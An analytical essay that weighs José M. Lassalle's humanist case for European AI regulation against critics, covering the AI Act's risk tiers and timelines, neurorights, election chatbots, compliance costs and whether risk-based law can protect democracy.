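Lassalle wavers on whether anyone intends AI to replace people. In the lecture he spoke of a goal hidden behind immersive applications, but also of a logic of substitution that might accompany the pursuit of strong AI "unconsciously". The second account is more plausible, because if customers pay for finished work and a machine can do it more cheaply, competition can push people out without anyone having planned it.

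Lassalle's talk of AI's "will to power" makes it harder to see who is responsible. López Blanco (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial*, argues that the risk comes from the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI, and that any supposed will in the machines is irrelevant. Lassalle would probably agree in part, since he also blames companies without ethical scruples.

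## Lassalle's case for European regulation and the case against it

If competition can push people out of their work without anyone planning it, technology companies' good intentions will not prevent it. Lassalle wants public law to limit what those companies can do with data and AI.

### Technological humanism as a programme

In his prologue to *Ciberleviatán*, Enrique Krauze sums up Lassalle's demands as ownership of personal data, new digital rights and a pact with technology. In his December 2022 lecture, Lassalle added neurorights and an education that equips people to judge machines. He calls the aim behind these demands technological humanism, and had already called it a necessity in a February 2020 interview with Montero.

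Locke's limits on consent would stop data owners from signing away control for good, so ownership need not lead to the kind of data market that Lassalle's other remedies avoid. EU data protection law already sets roughly similar limits, since people can withdraw consent and, in many cases, make a company erase their data.

Others also use the language of technological humanism. *El Libro blanco de la Comisión Europea* treats the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, a precursor to the AI Act, as an attempt to achieve it. Spain's Socialist digital minister, Óscar López, called for "global and humanist" governance of AI in a speech in Mexico City, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Cada vez somos más los países que, como México y España* (2026). López and Lassalle, a former conservative secretary of state, can agree on the phrase partly because it doesn't settle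 hard questions, such as whether an accurate diagnostic system should ever overrule a doctor.

Lassalle also wants Europe to have more technological power of its own. Catalunya Europa Foundation's *José M. Lassalle* describes a conference on Europe's preparations for 2030, where he said that data generated in Europe have a competitive advantage that the EU cannot exploit. He therefore partly agrees with critics of European regulation about the continent's weakness.

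### Digital rights and neurorights

Spain already has a non-binding list of digital rights, the *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (Gobierno de España, 2021). It has separate sections on AI and on neurotechnologies, which are devices that record or alter brain activity. Cotino Hueso's *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2024) explains that the charter is meant to influence legislation, court rulings and public policy, and singles out neurorights as one of the charter's special contributions. But the section on neurotechnologies is worded cautiously, stating that the law "may" regulate them to protect things like a person's control over their own identity.

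Chile has gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had recorded from the brain of a former senator, Guido Girardi. The court relied on the ordinary right to privacy as well as the new clause, so the case does not show that Chile needed the clause to protect him.

*¿Es positiva la tecnología?* (2025), an editorial in Fundación Telefónica's magazine *Telos*, argues that the digital age needs no new rights because dignity, privacy, equality and freedom remain the same, and only the setting in which the state must guarantee them has changed. This is persuasive for brain data, which privacy law can easily cover. A new right would add more if it protected something that older rights miss, and the best candidate is probably the freedom to decide without hidden influence.

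Neurorights also suit the immersive systems that Lassalle expected in 2022 better than they suit chatbots, which learn about users through typed conversation. Protections for brain recordings would not cover those conversations. A broad right to free decision might, but judges would then need a way to tell undue influence from ordinary persuasion.

### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Barrio, 2023, *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and the final regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

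Lassalle's 2019 column and 2020 lecture came before the AI Act was proposed. He gave his Washington lecture on 2 December 2022, four days before EU governments settled their common negotiating position. These texts show what he wanted from the law in general, but he could not have judged the finished Act in them. He may have done so in later columns. The comparison below between his aims and the Act is an inference from the earlier texts, and he might not accept all of it.

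Fundación Pablo VI compares the Act to a traffic light for uses of AI, because it aims to regulate those uses, not the technology itself. The Act bans a few practices, including manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

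The next tier below the bans is high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their suppliers must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in. For many other systems, the main duty is transparency. Chatbot suppliers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes must generally label them.

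General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

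The duties start at different times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Extra time, to February 2027, for existing systems to add machine-readable marks to AI content |
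| High-risk uses, such as credit and elections | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The last column gives the proposed dates, which the final amendment may change. In December 2025, Parliament and the governments had not yet agreed to the delay, although Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), a foundation linked to the Socialist party, describes it as a moratorium approved that month. The duties for most high-risk uses began four months ago under the original timetable but could still be a year away under the proposed one, so it is too early to measure their effects either way.

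### A chatbot that advises voters

If a political party commissioned a chatbot to win over undecided voters, the supplier would have to meet all the Act's duties for high-risk systems, because that category includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The chatbot would also have to disclose that it is a machine, but the party could still use it to persuade people.

The ban on manipulation would probably not apply. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and only if they seriously distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments relied mainly on factual claims. Some of these were false, but a mistake is not a purposefully deceptive technique. It would also be hard to prove that misleading one voter did significant harm.

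A voter could instead ask an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT which party to choose. Its developer did not design it to influence elections, so the high-risk duties probably don't apply, even though the advice may affect the vote just as much. The rules on general-purpose models offer some protection. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with these rules, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess.

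Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of voters whose views matched different parties. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Such bias can mislead voters even if nobody intended it, and a law that classifies systems largely by their intended purpose will often miss it.

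Carme Artigas, who helped negotiate the Act for EU governments during Spain's presidency of the Council, told Esteban García that not everything technically possible should be done. The Act's bans put that principle into law, but the principle is much harder to apply to advice a voter has asked for, because banning such advice would also restrict what adults may read and whom they may consult.

Lassalle complained in 2020 that an algorithm could refuse someone a credit card. The Act addresses this by treating credit scoring as high-risk and giving people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. It barely regulates his other example, film recommendations. It also does not stop people from losing the habit of judging for themselves or break up a technology oligopoly. The EU has a separate law aimed at the oligopoly, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how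 the largest platforms treat their rivals and business customers.

The Act does little for the education Lassalle wants. It requires companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, but requires nothing similar for the wider public. The Commission's 2025 proposal would weaken even this by replacing the companies' duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage companies to educate their staff.

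### Whether existing law is enough

Carlos López Blanco was Spain's secretary of state for telecommunications and the information society from 2002 to 2004, and later worked for Telefónica. In November 2026 he argued that, because the risks of AI come from human judgement, regulation should target people, not algorithms. López Blanco (2024) had already complained that misinformation and apocalyptic prophecies made it hard to find relevant information about AI.

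There is a good case for his view. An algorithm can't obey a law or pay a fine, and deceiving a customer is wrong whether a company does it with AI or with a leaflet. Laws built around a technology also go out of date quickly. During the negotiations, legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the 2021 proposal and rewrite its definition of AI. Four days after Parliament's vote, the economist Xavier Vives still quoted the 2021 wording in a column for Ara (2024), which covered software that pursues goals set by people.

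The argument partly fails as an objection to the Act, though, because the Act's duties already fall on the people and organisations that develop, sell or use AI. The real disagreement is over whether they need special duties before any harm occurs, or whether general laws can deal with harm once it happens.

General laws have achieved quite a lot. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country in March 2023 and allowed it back a month later, after OpenAI gave users more information and control. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. Lassalle's credit applicant therefore had some protection before the AI Act.

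These laws work less well when the victim can't find out what happened inside a system. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make such claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025 (Suarez Puga, 2026, *¿Regular para innovar?*). New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people only for injuries, damaged property and lost data. A voter who received slanted advice has suffered none of these. Duties imposed in advance have a clear advantage for that kind of harm.

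### Whether regulation costs Europe capacity

The economic objection is more serious. Documenting and testing a system costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the expense is hardest for small companies to bear. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main architect, acknowledged in an interview with Samila (2024), published in *La IA en Europa*, that it might hinder innovation. Suarez Puga also criticises Europe's zeal for regulation. If the rules keep European competitors small, Europeans will depend even more on the American companies that Lassalle wants to restrain.

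Research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law, which was meant to give people power over their data, gives this objection some support. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became more concentrated, and Google, one of the companies that held most of people's data, gained at least for a while.

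The comparison with AI is imperfect because the privacy law applied to almost every app that handled personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover a limited set of uses. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have depended on data that their users would rather not have given. But the studies show that compliance costs can drive small suppliers out, and the AI Act could have a similar effect.

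The Act is much harder to blame for the gap that already exists. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said in autumn 2026 that Europe still used AI less than the United States (Alameda Castillo, 2026, *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA*). But American companies had taken the lead well before the Act imposed any duties. Peña-López blames the gap on Europe's almost marginal public and private investment since the start of the digital era. He calls the Act a fairly good law, but a defensive reaction in a battle that Europe is losing for now. Among EU businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat. The Act did not stop adoption from growing, though most of its high-risk duties had not yet begun.

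The policy researcher Andrea Renda, interviewed in Funcas' *Europe's AI moment* (2025), warned against overestimating the Act's immediate impact, which applies equally to its critics and its admirers.

Some of the losses from regulation are also intended. The American lawyer Frank Pasquale accepts in Telos' *Necesitamos una inteligencia artificial al servicio de los humanos* (2024) that regulation will sometimes halt the development of a technology, but says this only redirects progress. A company that cannot sell emotion recognition to employers may build something more useful. Pasquale's argument works for harmful products, but not for a good medical system that a small company abandons because it can't afford the paperwork.

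Regulatory "sandboxes", where a business develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on the rules before selling it, could help that company. The Act requires every EU country to have access to one. In *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, Hidalgo (2026) argues for a common European structure, which he says would improve support for companies without relaxing the rules. Hidalgo works for Adigital, an association of digital businesses, so at least part of the industry wants clearer help with the rules, not just fewer of them.

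Sandboxes will not produce chips or data centres. El Mostrador's *Geopolítica de la IA (XV)* (2026) argues that a region needs material power, as well as good principles and well-written laws, to influence future rules. Óscar López wants part of that influence to come from alliances, and has called for middle powers to join in defining a technological "third way" (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). Lassalle's complaint about Europe's unused data also suggests that laws are not enough, but his programme would be stronger if it said how Europe should pay for the capacity it lacks.

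### Whether a risk-based law can protect democracy

Jordi Regí Rodríguez (2026) gives a different reason for thinking the Act's approach is too narrow. He argues that AI is an infrastructure with constitutional effects, so technical risk management is not a sufficient basis for regulating it. In his view, the law also needs a constitutional and humanist foundation, from which he derives limits on what automated systems may decide.

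Suppose a system decides who loses a disability benefit and makes fewer mistakes than officials do. A risk manager would ask whether its error rate is acceptable and whether someone can correct the errors. On Regí's approach, the state may owe people a human decision in some cases, however accurate the machine is. This view is close to Lassalle's humanism.

The Act already contains some limits of this kind. A government can't escape the ban on social scoring by making its scores more accurate. Fundación Bankinter's *Balancing without overdoing it* quotes the Act's purpose, which includes protecting democracy and the rule of law as well as health and safety. Patroni Griffi (2026) describes the Act as "applied constitutionalism" in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Regí's criticism therefore fits the high-risk rules better than the Act as a whole.

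Under those rules, each system is assessed separately, while damage to democracy usually builds up across many. Five chatbots could each pass even if all five nudged voters the same way. The systemic-risk rules are better suited because they cover effects on "society as a whole", but they still start from individual models. Under them, the developer also makes the first assessment of its own product.

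The negotiations were also not immune to pressure from technology companies, as Presno Linera (2025) notes in *Il Regolamento europeo sull’intelligenza artificiale*. Some of that pressure was European. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had AI companies of their own to protect, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Influence over the drafting is especially valuable because, as Nemitz argues in *La democracia en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy will depend largely on the form of regulation chosen.

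Constitutional limits would be harder to lobby away or postpone than the Act's high-risk duties. But they would hand more decisions to judges, which should worry a critic of technocracy. An international treaty is another option, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted one on AI in 2024. The treaty explicitly covers democracy and the rule of law, but lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. Díaz Galán (2025), in *The legal regulation of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe*, calls the treaty and the AI Act two decisive but insufficient steps.

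Romania's 2024 presidential election is a warning against relying on risk assessments alone. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, had required TikTok since 2023 to assess and reduce the risks its service posed to elections. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the first round. The ruling cancelled more than nine million votes, and Romanians did not elect a president until May 2025.
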